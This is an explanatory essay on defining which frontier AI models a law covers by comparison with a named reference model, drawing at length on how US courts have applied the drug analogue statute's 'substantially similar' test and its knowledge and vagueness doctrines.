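# Regulating Frontier AI by Comparison with a Named Reference Model

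## What it means to regulate an AI model by comparing it with another

A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence usually cover only a small group of models, so they need a test for deciding which ones. The test can be a numerical threshold, as in California's SB 53, a transparency law of September 2025 that covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It can also be a comparison with a named model. A legislature could, for example, apply a law to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 "and anything similar".

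A developer can calculate whether California's test will cover a planned model before paying for any computer time. The test uses training compute, the number of operations that go into training a model. For a standard language model, engineers estimate this as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights) times the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just enough for the law to cover it. The developer can't do a similar calculation for a rule that covers "anything similar" to a named model, because that phrase doesn't specify whether the models must be similar in how they were built or in what they can do, or how similar they must be.

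A rule that regulates AI models by comparison names one model, the reference model, and applies to other models that resemble it. A model that falls under the rule only because of this resemblance is an analogue. The term comes from a US drug statute that since 1986 has treated substances "substantially similar" to a listed drug as if they were on the list.

### Four forms of comparison

"And anything similar" could mean several different rules. The narrowest covers only the named model. The US Commerce Department took this approach in June 2026, when it required an export licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes this wording from the department's letter. Even a model's name can be ambiguous. OpenAI offered more than one version of GPT-4 under that name during 2023, so a rule that named GPT-4 would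 have had to specify the version.

A wider rule also covers models derived from the named one, which can be made in many ways. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on extra data. Distillation trains a new model on a stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions, which requires no access to the stronger model's weights. Engineers can also shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely or by deleting some of them. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that such methods yield smaller models that inherit much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of its cost. New York's legislators at first included distilled models in their frontier AI law, then removed them in March 2026.

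Unlike a rule based on derivation, a rule based on capability covers any model that performs as well as the reference model, even one that a company built from scratch with its own data and methods. California came close to enacting a rule of this type. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces a clause from the May 2024 version of SB 1047, a bill that the governor later vetoed. The clause covered models whose training compute was large enough that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Its reference was therefore a group of models, defined by training compute and year.

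The last form compares a model with the most advanced models at the time. The European Union's AI Act does this in its definition of "high-impact capabilities". Nobody has to name the reference model, which changes whenever a laboratory releases a stronger one.

One of these forms can cover a model that another excludes. A small model distilled from Mythos might be far weaker than Mythos, which makes it derived but not equally capable. A rival's independently trained model might match Mythos on every test without being derived from it. The evidence also differs, since training records bear on derivation and test results on capability. The word "similar" creates a further problem. If model B is similar to the reference A, and C is similar to B, C may still be quite different from A. Unless the drafters specify that every model must be compared with A, coverage can gradually extend to models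 that are unlike A.

### The 2023 letter and "more powerful than GPT-4"

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was an early and very public use of a named model as a benchmark. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published this open letter on 22 March 2023, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed it. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, released eight days earlier. The letter also called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. But it did not define "more powerful" by any test, score or amount of compute, so there was no standard for verifying the pause.

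Nine days later the institute published its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which addressed the complaint that "we don't even know what 'more powerful than GPT-4' means". The institute replied that most researchers regarded total training computation as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs "exceeding some threshold", but it gave no figure. Elsewhere in the same document it described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4". Size is a different property from power, because a model can have more parameters than another and be worse at nearly everything. OpenAI had left GPT-4's size and training compute out of its technical report, so a rival laboratory could not have looked up the limit.

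A rough benchmark may have been good enough for an appeal to what the institute called "a very small pool of actors", but a law with penalties needs something firmer. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold turned "more advanced than today's models" into a fixed number. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that 10^26 was chosen partly because a model of that size would be a significant step beyond the most capable models of the time, which had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer.

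### Rules, standards and lists

Lawyers distinguish rules, which are precise tests such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, from standards, which are open ones such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. A legislature that writes a rule decides beforehand what is allowed, whereas a standard leaves much of that decision to an official or a judge who looks at the conduct afterwards. The 10^26 threshold is a rule, and "anything similar" is a standard. Executive Order 14110 contained both types of test, the threshold and a broad definition covering models with "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security.

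A legislator would choose the open version mostly because a comparison covers a new product on the day it appears, while a list must first be updated. Drug control relies on scheduling, which means placing a substance on a legal list of controlled drugs, with duties and penalties that depend on the list. A chemist who alters a few atoms of a listed drug has a new, unlisted substance and can sell it until officials add it, by which time there may be another. A list of AI models would have the same weakness. To amend a regulation, a US agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations*.

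A rule can also apply to everything that is not on a list. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals it already knows about, and any substance not on the list counts as "new" and needs clearance before manufacture. This removes the lag entirely, but it does so by covering every unfamiliar product, including harmless ones. A similar rule for AI would cover a very large number of models, because hobbyists modify them by the thousand.

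When a law defines the models it covers by comparison with another model, nobody knows in advance exactly which models are covered. A company unsure whether the law applies to it may spend heavily on duties it does not have, or may wrongly assume it is exempt and face a penalty. The uncertainty also harms the public by weakening compliance and increasing litigation over the law's scope. In the United States, the constitutional doctrine of vagueness also limits such laws. A court will strike down a law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if its wording is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

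As a middle course, the legislature can enact the standard and an agency can periodically translate it into numbers. This became harder in the United States in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* applies this change to the SB 1047 clause. Suppose Congress passed a law with the same wording, and an agency then announced how much compute counted as enough to match a 2024 model this year. Unless Congress had expressly given the agency that job, a developer could challenge the figure, and the court would interpret the statute for itself.

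### What there is to measure

Training compute is popular with legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it fairly easily. But it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability if one developer has better methods, and methods keep improving.

Capability tests measure more directly what a model can do. The usual test is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks or questions. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. But it is hard to design a good test for a system that does almost everything. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 report from the evaluation organisation METR, describes those capabilities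 as "getting harder to measure". Tests also cannot be run on a model that does not exist yet, so a rule based on them can govern release much more easily than training.

Some researchers at the leading companies favour a measure between the two, called pretraining loss. It records how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, before the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's side but warned of drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One difficulty is that loss is measured before the later stage, so if two models have equal loss and one then gets much better later training, the loss figures will not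 show the difference.

Access to a model determines how easily anyone can take these measurements. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so every developer and every court's expert can test the same model, which makes it a convenient reference. But anyone can also modify it, so derived versions multiply without regulators monitoring them. Outsiders can see only the answers a closed model returns, and only for as long as the company lets them.

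### Four questions for any such rule

Whether a comparison works in practice depends on whether the regulated party can tell in advance that the rule applies, whether a redesign can escape it, who has to prove similarity and how, and what happens as the reference model ages. California's SB 53 addresses some similar questions. From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year and consider how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The law does not list redesign among these considerations.

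The main weakness of comparisons seems to be that a company may not know in advance how its model will compare with the reference, though some comparisons are worse in this respect than others. A company that fine-tunes a named model knows that it has done so. A company training from scratch may have only a forecast of whether its model will equal the reference. If the reference is "the best of the day", the result also depends on what competitors release in the meantime.

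The wording of a rule is tested when companies try to design around it, which means changing a product so that it falls outside the rule while keeping most of what made the original useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, addressed the related problem of defining which uses of computing power count as making AI more capable. They wanted a definition that would hold up even if companies adjusted or relabelled their work to avoid it, and on which reasonable experts would largely agree. They noted that counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements. Rules based on similarity involve the same trade-off, since the looser the resemblance a law requires, the harder the law is to escape and the more innocent products it covers.

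The developer has the training records and usually the best test results, while a prosecutor or regulator starts with neither. The law can therefore put the burden of proof on the developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. To rebut this, the developer has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models.

Any kind of reference can become outdated, including a numerical threshold. When the US government chose 10^26 operations as its threshold in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the category was meant to hold only a handful. The threshold has also begun to miss models it was meant to cover. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude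 models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had used less than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure was consistent with the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

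A moving reference avoids that decay, but it means a model can drop out of the regulated group because its rivals improved, even though it can still do everything it could do before. A fixed reference model can be lost, unlike a listed drug, which a chemist can make again decades after the listing. A closed AI model lasts only as long as its developer keeps the weights and the means to run them. Once those are gone, a court that has to compare a new model with it may have only old test scores to go on.

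## The US drug analogue statute and how courts decide that two substances are similar

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I carries the heaviest penalties and holds drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II holds dangerous drugs that doctors may still prescribe, including fentanyl, a synthetic painkiller far stronger than morphine. Most entries name one particular chemical, so they don't cover close variants. In the early 1980s, dealers in California sold a powder as "China White", supposedly very pure heroin. It was actually alpha-methylfentanyl, which is fentanyl with one small group of atoms added. No schedule listed it, so selling it wasn't a drug crime. When the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) listed it in 1981, underground chemists moved on to other variants, including 3-methylfentanyl, which is stronger than fentanyl.

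Two lawyers with a laboratory in the basement of their office tried to make MPPP, a substitute for heroin. They let the reaction reach the wrong temperature and acidity, and the batch contained a poison that left users with the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Because MPPP was not on the list of controlled substances, federal prosecutors had no drug law to charge them under.

In 1984 Congress gave the government a faster way to list drugs temporarily, but officials still had to identify each new drug first. According to Babcock (1992) in *US v Damon S Forbes*, an early ruling on the analogue law, the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in 1985 that the police were a step behind the chemists. After a year of competing bills, Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act in October 1986, as part of a much larger drug law.

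### What the statute requires

The Act added a definition to the federal drug code, at section 802(32) of Title 21, and a rule about its legal consequences, at section 813. The definition has three clauses. Clause (i) requires a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Clause (ii) requires a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect "substantially similar to or greater than" that of such a drug. Clause (iii) covers a substance that a particular person represents, or intends, to have such an effect, whether or not it does.

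Clause (ii) excludes a drug whose effect is far weaker than its reference's, but not one whose effect is far stronger. The clause on model performance in California's SB 1047 used the same phrase, "or greater". The definition also lets the prosecutor choose the reference drug from the two schedules. It doesn't expressly require the same drug for structure and for effect, though a judge can tell the jury to use one drug for both.

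Under section 813, federal law treats an analogue as a Schedule I drug "to the extent intended for human consumption". An analogue of fentanyl is therefore scheduled more strictly than fentanyl itself. The rule at first applied only within the drug statutes, but a 1988 amendment, recorded in the official code on govinfo, extended it to "any Federal law".

The human consumption requirement protects people who sell the same chemicals as solvents or laboratory supplies. Drug sellers responded by printing "not for human consumption" on their packets. In 2013 the Eighth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, held that such a label doesn't settle what a seller intended. The case involved a man whose "bath powder" contained the stimulant mephedrone. Congress added a similar rule to section 813 in 2018, along with factors for courts to consider. PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §813* summarises these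 factors, which include how the seller marketed the product, whether it works for its advertised purpose, whether its price is unusual, and whether the seller knew that people would swallow or inhale it.

*United States v. Galecki* (Collins, 2023) illustrates the price factor. The two appellants had sold "spice", plant material laced with a synthetic version of the active chemicals in cannabis, which their company, Zencense, called potpourri. A genuine potpourri maker charged shops about $18 for eight ounces, while Zencense charged around $7.50 for a gram, more than 90 times as much by weight. Zencense also instructed its sales staff, in a script, to ask shops whether they sold pipes and to end the call if they didn't.

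Finally, the definition excludes drugs that are already on a schedule, drugs with an approved new drug application, and substances that a researcher is testing within the terms of an investigational exemption. It also excludes substances not intended for human consumption before such an exemption takes effect. A company can therefore develop a close relative of an opioid as a medicine without committing drug trafficking. In a prosecution, the government must also prove that the defendant had the knowledge about the substance that the Supreme Court specified in *McFadden* in 2015.

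### "And" or "or"

The definition has three clauses, with "or" before the last and no "and" between them. On an ordinary reading, a substance that met any one clause would be an analogue, and prosecutors argued for that reading in the early cases.

Babcock pointed out that, under that reading, concentrated alcohol or caffeine would count as an analogue because of its effect alone, and powdered sugar would become one whenever a seller passed it off as cocaine. Babcock concluded that a substance must satisfy the structure clause and at least one of the two clauses on effect. The legislative history supported this conclusion. The House of Representatives had drafted the same three clauses with an "and" after the first, and its report gave coffee as an example of a stimulant that the law would not cover. The final text omitted the "and", "inexplicably" in Babcock's word.

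Babcock's argument from grammar is weaker than the arguments from absurd results and the House draft. Babcock reads the "which" that introduces the clauses on effect as referring to "chemical structure", but it could just as well refer to "a substance" in the opening words. Most courts have still accepted the conclusion. Collins lists decisions from five appeal courts that require both structure and effect, including *Makkar*, which Neil Gorsuch wrote before joining the Supreme Court. In *United States v. Demott* (2018), the Second Circuit called the wording "arguably unclear" and assumed that both are required. The Supreme Court has never decided the point, mainly because the government now concedes it.

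The concession that an analogue must resemble a listed drug in both structure and effect matters because many harmless chemicals have a similar structure, and many legal products are stimulants. When both requirements apply, a loose test of structural similarity does less harm, because the effect requirement excludes most of the innocent substances that the test lets in. Judges have repeatedly relied on this when defendants argued that "substantially similar" has no clear meaning.

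### Alpha-ethyltryptamine

Damon Forbes and several others faced charges in Colorado for distributing alpha-ethyltryptamine, or AET. The drug company Upjohn had sold it as an antidepressant in the early 1960s but withdrawn it because of toxic side effects. Thirty years later anyone could still order it from chemical suppliers, and the defendants allegedly got theirs from one by mail. The government said AET was an analogue of DMT and DET, two hallucinogens in Schedule I.

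All three molecules share a backbone called tryptamine, a double ring with a short chain that ends in a nitrogen atom. In DMT, two methyl groups (one carbon each) are attached to that nitrogen. In DET, two ethyl groups (two carbons each) are attached there. AET has neither pair, but has a single ethyl group on the carbon next to the nitrogen. AET and DMT contain the same atoms, C12H16N2, in different arrangements, so counting atoms could not have settled the case.

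Frank Sapienza, a DEA chemist, testified that the structures of AET, DMT and DET were substantially similar because all three are tryptamines. Roger Ely, also a DEA chemist, disagreed, pointing to the nitrogen end of the molecules, where AET is a primary amine (one carbon attached to the nitrogen) and DMT and DET are tertiary amines (three carbons attached). Two neuropharmacologists from the University of Colorado agreed with Ely and added that a chemist couldn't make AET by modifying DMT or DET. Sapienza agreed that AET couldn't be made this way, and acknowledged that reputable scientists disagreed even about the method for judging structural similarity.

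In 1990 a federal prosecutor had declined to charge Forbes over AET because of Ely's opinion, and Forbes had obtained the paperwork. Two years later the same office charged him for the same conduct. Babcock found that only the prosecutors and their choice of chemist had changed, and he dismissed the case before trial. He held that the definition was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET because it gave no fair warning and left enforcement to the whim of officials.

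*Forbes* is the major victory for defendants under the Act, but it rests on unusual facts. The defendants had not designed AET, which predated the Act by a quarter of a century. Judge Babcock also believed that the government didn't have to prove that defendants knew of the similarity, which is no longer a safe assumption after *McFadden*. The ruling didn't protect later sellers of AET, because the DEA soon moved to add it to the list of controlled substances by temporary order, citing stimulant and hallucinogenic properties similar to those of DMT and DET.

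### 1,4-butanediol

The next dispute concerned a much simpler pair of molecules. GHB is a depressant that Congress placed in Schedule I in 2000, after its use in sexual assaults. 1,4-butanediol is an industrial solvent. Each has a chain of four carbon atoms with an alcohol group at one end. GHB has an acid group at the other end, where 1,4-butanediol has a second alcohol group. The only difference is that the solvent has two hydrogen atoms in place of one of GHB's oxygen atoms. Enzymes in the human body turn 1,4-butanediol into GHB in two steps.

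Thomas Washam, who worked at a nutrition shop in Texas, looked up the law and saw that GHB was illegal but 1,4-butanediol was not listed. He began importing 1,4-butanediol from Mexico, and in 2001 he agreed to sell 1,500 bottles for $55,000 to a buyer who was working with the police. *United States v. Washam* (Beam, 2002) describes a trial with two experts on each side. For the government, a scientist from the National Institutes of Health explained that 1,4-butanediol converts into GHB in the body and linked it to at least two deaths. A DEA chemist said the two structures were substantially similar despite one difference at one end of the molecule. For the defence, a chemistry professor replied that this difference was in the functional group, the part of a molecule that largely determines how it behaves and that chemists use to classify it. A physician with a doctorate in pharmacology added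 that GHB is 100 billion times more acidic than 1,4-butanediol.

The jury convicted Washam, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the verdict. Beam reasoned that an analogue must differ from the listed drug in some way, or it would be the listed drug. Experts didn't have to agree, so long as the law gave an ordinary person adequate warning. Beam found that warning in the body's conversion of the substance into GHB, its similar effect, and a 2000 official notice describing the two substances as structurally similar. Washam pointed out that the body also turns MSG, a common food additive, into GHB. Beam answered that MSG doesn't have GHB's effects and nobody sells it for them, so the second requirement excludes it.

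Three months earlier, a trial judge in New York had reached the opposite result on the same two molecules. Todd Roberts and Michael Toback were charged with selling 1,4-butanediol through a health food shop. Two chemistry professors testified for them, and a DEA polymer chemist for the government. The experts agreed on nearly all the facts, including some that hadn't featured in Washam's appeal. They agreed that 1,4-butanediol's chain is straight while GHB's folds over on itself, and that the two give quite different readings in nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard technique for identifying molecules. (In Washam's trial, the DEA's chemist had called both compounds linear.) They disagreed over which of these facts counted as "structure". The professors thought all of them did. The DEA chemist said that functional groups were about properties rather than structure, and relied on the molecules'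 flat diagrams, which look much alike. Because the experts couldn't agree even on a method, the judge ruled the law too vague and dismissed the charges.

The Second Circuit reinstated the charges. In *United States v. Roberts*, Calabresi (2004) rejected both of the government's proposed tests. He reasoned that a two-atom difference isn't always trivial, because in another molecule two atoms might change everything that matters. He also reasoned that conversion into GHB in the body isn't always enough, because the resulting substance is GHB itself, not something similar to it. But he found the two facts sufficient together, because the conversion showed that the resemblance on paper was "of a material and relevant sort", given the Act's purpose. The experts' finer distinctions therefore didn't matter, though he allowed that their disagreement might count in a less obvious case.

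Two chemicals related to GHB show how far the reasoning extends. GBL is a closed ring, so its structure looks less like GHB than the solvent's does, but the body converts it into GHB, and the Eleventh Circuit held in 2002 that sellers had fair notice that it was an analogue. GVL is a ring with an extra methyl group, and the body doesn't convert it into GHB. In *United States v. John Berger*, in 2009, the Eighth Circuit concluded that GVL was not an analogue. The courts seem to have given more weight to conversion in the body than to how the structures look in a diagram.

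### XLR-11 and the DEA chemist who disagreed

The reference drug in the Zencense prosecutions was JWH-018, and nobody argued that the body converts XLR-11 into it or the reverse, which would have made XLR-11 an easier case. Both molecules have a central double ring called an indole and a tail of five carbons. JWH-018 also has a bulky head made of two flat rings, called the naphthyl group. XLR-11 instead has a tetramethylcyclopropyl group, which is a small triangle of carbons with four more carbons attached, and it has a fluorine atom at the end of its tail. A third compound, UR-144, is XLR-11 without the fluorine, which makes it slightly closer to JWH-018.

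Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie, who ran Zencense, were using XLR-11 by the spring of 2012, about a year before the DEA listed it. That spring, the DEA section that classifies analogues asked Arthur Berrier, a senior research chemist in the agency's forensic office, to compare UR-144 with JWH-018. Berrier concluded that they were not substantially similar in structure, but the section later decided that they were.

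The government first tried the two men in Virginia, and blocked their attempts to call Berrier as a witness. The first jury couldn't agree on any count. The second told the judge in a note that it was "basically hung" on substantial similarity, and convicted only after the judge urged it to keep trying. In *United States v. Charles Ritchie* (Shedd, 2018), the Fourth Circuit set those convictions aside and told the trial judge to consider whether Berrier's evidence mattered. The trial judge decided it didn't, because two chemistry professors had already given the jury the same opinion. In *United States v. Benjamin Galecki* (Agee, 2019), the Fourth Circuit disagreed and ordered a new trial. Prosecutors had been able to portray the professors as "hired guns", but they couldn't have said that about a chemist who had formed his view while doing his job at the DEA. A jury that had struggled with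 the question might well have reached a different verdict if it had heard from him.

In a separate prosecution in Nevada, the jury did hear Berrier. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Felman, Yanes and Breslow, 2024) gives the fullest account of that evidence, but it is partisan, because in it the defendants' lawyers ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Gregory Endres, the prosecution's first chemist, thought the structures substantially similar because the centre was identical and the changes at either end didn't seem significant enough. But he also agreed that the judgement was subjective, that he had applied his "own criteria", and that chemists who disagreed with him were being reasonable. Gregory Dudley, a professor testifying for the defence, called the new head group a significant change and said that the scientific consensus was against similarity. A second government chemist,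 from the DEA, agreed with Endres's conclusion but not with his choice of properties to compare. The government had less difficulty showing that the effects were similar. Its pharmacologist, Jordan Trecki, testified that the changes had "retained and actually intensified" the drug's action.

The jury convicted both men over XLR-11, and each received 20 years. But it acquitted them on two counts involving AM-2201, another alleged analogue. AM-2201 differs from JWH-018 only by a fluorine atom on its tail, so by any structural measure it is far closer to JWH-018 than XLR-11 is. These results are hard to reconcile with any theory of structural similarity, though juries don't give reasons, and this one may have had doubts about something other than chemistry.

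The Ninth Circuit upheld the drug convictions. Collins held that prosecutors can prove similar structure by showing that the substance shares a significant core of structure with the listed drug and that the remaining differences do not materially affect its "relevant characteristics". XLR-11 met this test because the core was identical and the new head group wouldn't materially affect how the molecule binds to cannabinoid receptors in the brain. Felman and colleagues objected that indoles are widespread in nature and in medicine, so almost any drug with a similar effect would also count as similar in structure under this test.

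That objection has some force. A drug of this type produces its effect by binding to a receptor, so a court that excuses structural differences because they don't disturb the binding is using evidence about effect to decide the question about structure. "Material difference" also seems to mean a loss of potency here, since Trecki's evidence was that the fluorine made the drug stronger. Collins replied, in substance, that the two requirements can work together. A small change in structure sometimes destroys a drug's effect, which pharmacologists call an activity cliff, and the altered substance would then fail the test. That's true, but it would fail because of the effect requirement. This leaves open how different in structure two molecules with similar effects can be before the structural requirement alone excludes one.

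### No agreed test, and a new jury each time

Before the Act passed, the American Chemical Society assured the Senate that "substantially similar" chemical structure was a phrase "meaningful to scientists". *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024), the government's answer to the Zencense petition, still relied on that assurance nearly forty years later. The trials don't support that assurance very well, because in each of them competent chemists gave accurate and largely matching descriptions of the same molecules but disagreed about whether they were similar.

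The reason seems to be that chemists compare molecules for particular purposes. A chemist planning a synthesis wants to know whether one molecule can be made from another, and would find AET unlike DMT. A chemist predicting reactions looks at functional groups, and would find 1,4-butanediol unlike GHB. A pharmacologist looks at the shape that fits a receptor, and might find XLR-11 quite like JWH-018. Software can produce a numerical similarity score, but Congress didn't specify a score, a cut-off or the purpose of the comparison. According to an expert report that Felman and colleagues attached to their petition, a group of independent scientists once tried to agree on a method for evaluating analogues, but disbanded after failing to settle on criteria.

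A jury still decides whether the substance is an analogue, because that is an element of the offence. In a US criminal trial, the jury must find every element beyond a reasonable doubt unless the defendant gives up that right. Prelogar and colleagues argue that this is normal, since juries often weigh rival experts on DNA and fingerprints. But whether a defendant touched a glass has a true answer even when fingerprint examiners disagree about it. The chemists in Nevada knew the full structure of both molecules and disagreed about how much difference is too much. The judge told the jury only that "substantially similar" had its everyday meaning.

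A verdict also applies only to its own case. A court can't hold a new defendant to the result of an earlier trial, because that defendant had no chance to contest the evidence there. The government isn't bound either, since the Supreme Court refused in *Standefer* (1980) to let one defendant rely on another's acquittal. A ruling on appeal doesn't make a substance an analogue for everyone. The appeal court asks whether the law was clear enough and whether a rational jury could have reached its verdict, and a rational jury might also have reached the opposite verdict.

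As a result, juries have reached different outcomes on the same molecule, XLR-11. One Virginia jury deadlocked, and another convicted with difficulty, but its verdict was later overturned. The Nevada jury convicted. So did the jury that tried a man named Way, whose charge used the compound's other name, 5-F-UR-144; the Ninth Circuit (2020) decided his appeal. In Texas, according to Felman and colleagues, a jury acquitted a retail chain and its owners of every analogue offence, although the products on trial were Zencense's own.

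### Lists, standards and the speed of the market

Kau (2008), in *Flashback to the Federal Analog Act of 1986*, defended Congress's combination of a list of named drugs and a flexible standard. There is a good economic case for this combination. Listing a drug takes work once and saves work in every later trial, which is well worth it for heroin but less so for a compound that dealers sell for one summer. The standard covers these short-lived compounds and reduces the reward for making a trivial change to a molecule. Additions to the list also keep the standard up to date. Once the DEA had added XLR-11 to Schedule I, prosecutors no longer needed chemists to argue about its similarity to a listed drug, and XLR-11 could itself serve as the reference for later compounds.

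Mandell argued in 2017, after the boom in synthetic cannabinoids, that the Act fails against designer drugs. *Not for Human Consumption* (2015) had already blamed imprecise and overly broad standards for confusing prosecutors, and *Unique Challenges of Synthetic Drugs* (2014) had said the Act was outdated and left the legality of new drugs ambiguous.

The spice trade offers some evidence for the critics. Makers used JWH-018 until the government listed it in March 2011, then AM-2201 until the government listed that too in July 2012, by which time XLR-11 was already on sale. If sellers had treated the similarity standard as the limit, they would have had little reason to time their changes to the list. A Zencense employee testified that the company was "just staying one step ahead of legality". But the company also hid stock and mislabelled imports, which suggests that its owners didn't feel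 entirely safe selling unlisted substances. Trial records also can't show how many people the Act kept out of the business.

Listing the drug was surprisingly fast compared with prosecuting people under the standard. The DEA added XLR-11 to Schedule I in May 2013, roughly a year after Zencense began using it, while the prosecution that depended on the standard was still before the Supreme Court in October 2024. The standard worked, slowly and with mixed results, as a way to punish people who had sold an unlisted drug. It was much less useful to anyone trying to work out in 2012 whether XLR-11 was legal, when the DEA's own chemist thought its closest relative was not an analogue.

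Calabresi suggested in a footnote to *Roberts* that Congress could have listed the known analogues itself and let an official such as the Attorney General add to them, which would have given the public clear notice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop the Importation and Trafficking of Synthetic Analogues Act of 2017* partly followed this approach. It proposed a new "Schedule A" for substances that had both a structure substantially similar to a listed drug's and a matching effect, actual or predicted. The Attorney General would have judged each substance's similarity once for all cases and published the decision. The bill passed the House in 2018 but never became law.

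## What a defendant must know, and when a similarity test is too vague

When a drug isn't on any list, a seller may not know that it is illegal. US criminal law deals with this partly through a knowledge requirement, which sets out what prosecutors must prove the defendant knew, and partly through the vagueness doctrine, which lets a court refuse to enforce an unclear law. Judges tolerate vaguer wording in a law that punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

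### Bath salts in Charlottesville

Until 2015, federal appeal courts disagreed about what the seller of an analogue had to know. The Supreme Court took up the question in the case of Stephen McFadden, who supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders that imitate drugs such as cocaine and methamphetamine. According to the Court's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, McFadden compared the powders to cocaine and crystal meth. He labelled some products as free of certain controlled substances and their analogues, so he had apparently heard of the analogue law.

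At trial, McFadden said he hadn't known that the law treated his powders as controlled substances. The prosecution wanted the jury to decide only whether he had knowingly distributed something that was in fact an analogue, and meant people to consume it. McFadden wanted the jury to decide whether he knew that the powders had an analogue's characteristics, including its chemical structure. The judge compromised by requiring jurors to find that McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with effects substantially similar to a controlled drug's, and that he meant people to consume it. They didn't have to find that he knew anything about the structure or the law. They convicted him on all nine counts. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict, holding that the only mental element was the intent that people consume the drug.

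All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the instruction was wrong. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for eight of them, began with the main drug-trafficking offence, which is "knowingly" distributing "a controlled substance". He read "knowingly" as covering both the substance and the act of distributing it. Courts must treat an analogue as a Schedule I drug, so the same requirement applies to analogues. Prosecutors can meet it in two ways.

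Prosecutors can show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, whether as a scheduled drug or as an analogue, even if he didn't know which substance it was. Thomas gave the example of a man who hands out white powder for a drug gang, knowing that it is a scheduled drug but not which one. Alternatively, they can show that the defendant knew the features that make the substance an analogue, even if he had never heard of the analogue law. Thomas compared this defendant to a dealer who knows he is selling heroin but doesn't know that heroin is on the schedules, which is ignorance of the law and normally no excuse.

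Thomas rejected the government's fallback argument that a defendant need only know that the substance was illegal or regulated under some law. The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the faulty instruction had made any difference.

Chief Justice John Roberts objected to the part of the reasoning that suggested knowing a drug's identity is enough. He argued that someone can know a drug's name without knowing that it's controlled. Dextromethorphan and hydrocodone both suppress coughs, and people take both for pleasure, but only hydrocodone is a controlled substance. A seller learns even less from an analogue's name, because it isn't on any schedule. In a footnote to *United States v. Requena* (2020), the Second Circuit resolved the point in defendants' favour, reading *McFadden* to require knowledge of the chemical and pharmacological features themselves. On that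 reading, someone who knows that a bottle contains 1,4-butanediol, but not that it resembles GHB, doesn't have the second kind of knowledge.

### Knowing that two things are similar

McFadden also argued that the law would be too vague unless the Court adopted his version of the knowledge requirement. Thomas replied that any knowledge requirement eases vagueness, because it narrows the law and limits prosecutors' discretion. This is clearly right for most crimes, since a person can't commit an offence that requires knowledge by accident, but less clearly right here, because what the defendant has to know includes the vague part of the law.

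A seller might know the position of every atom in XLR-11 and JWH-018, and what both do to the people who smoke them. It isn't obvious whether that seller also knows that the structures are "substantially similar". If knowing the underlying facts is enough, the knowledge requirement protects a shop assistant who had no idea what was in the packet, but it doesn't help a chemist work out which structures count as substantially similar. If the seller must also have believed that the structures were substantially similar, then Arthur Berrier, the DEA chemist who concluded that UR-144 wasn't similar to JWH-018, could have sold UR-144 without the required knowledge. Thomas wrote that a defendant who knows a substance's features "knows all of the facts that make his conduct illegal", but one of those features is substantial similarity, which is a judgement about the facts.

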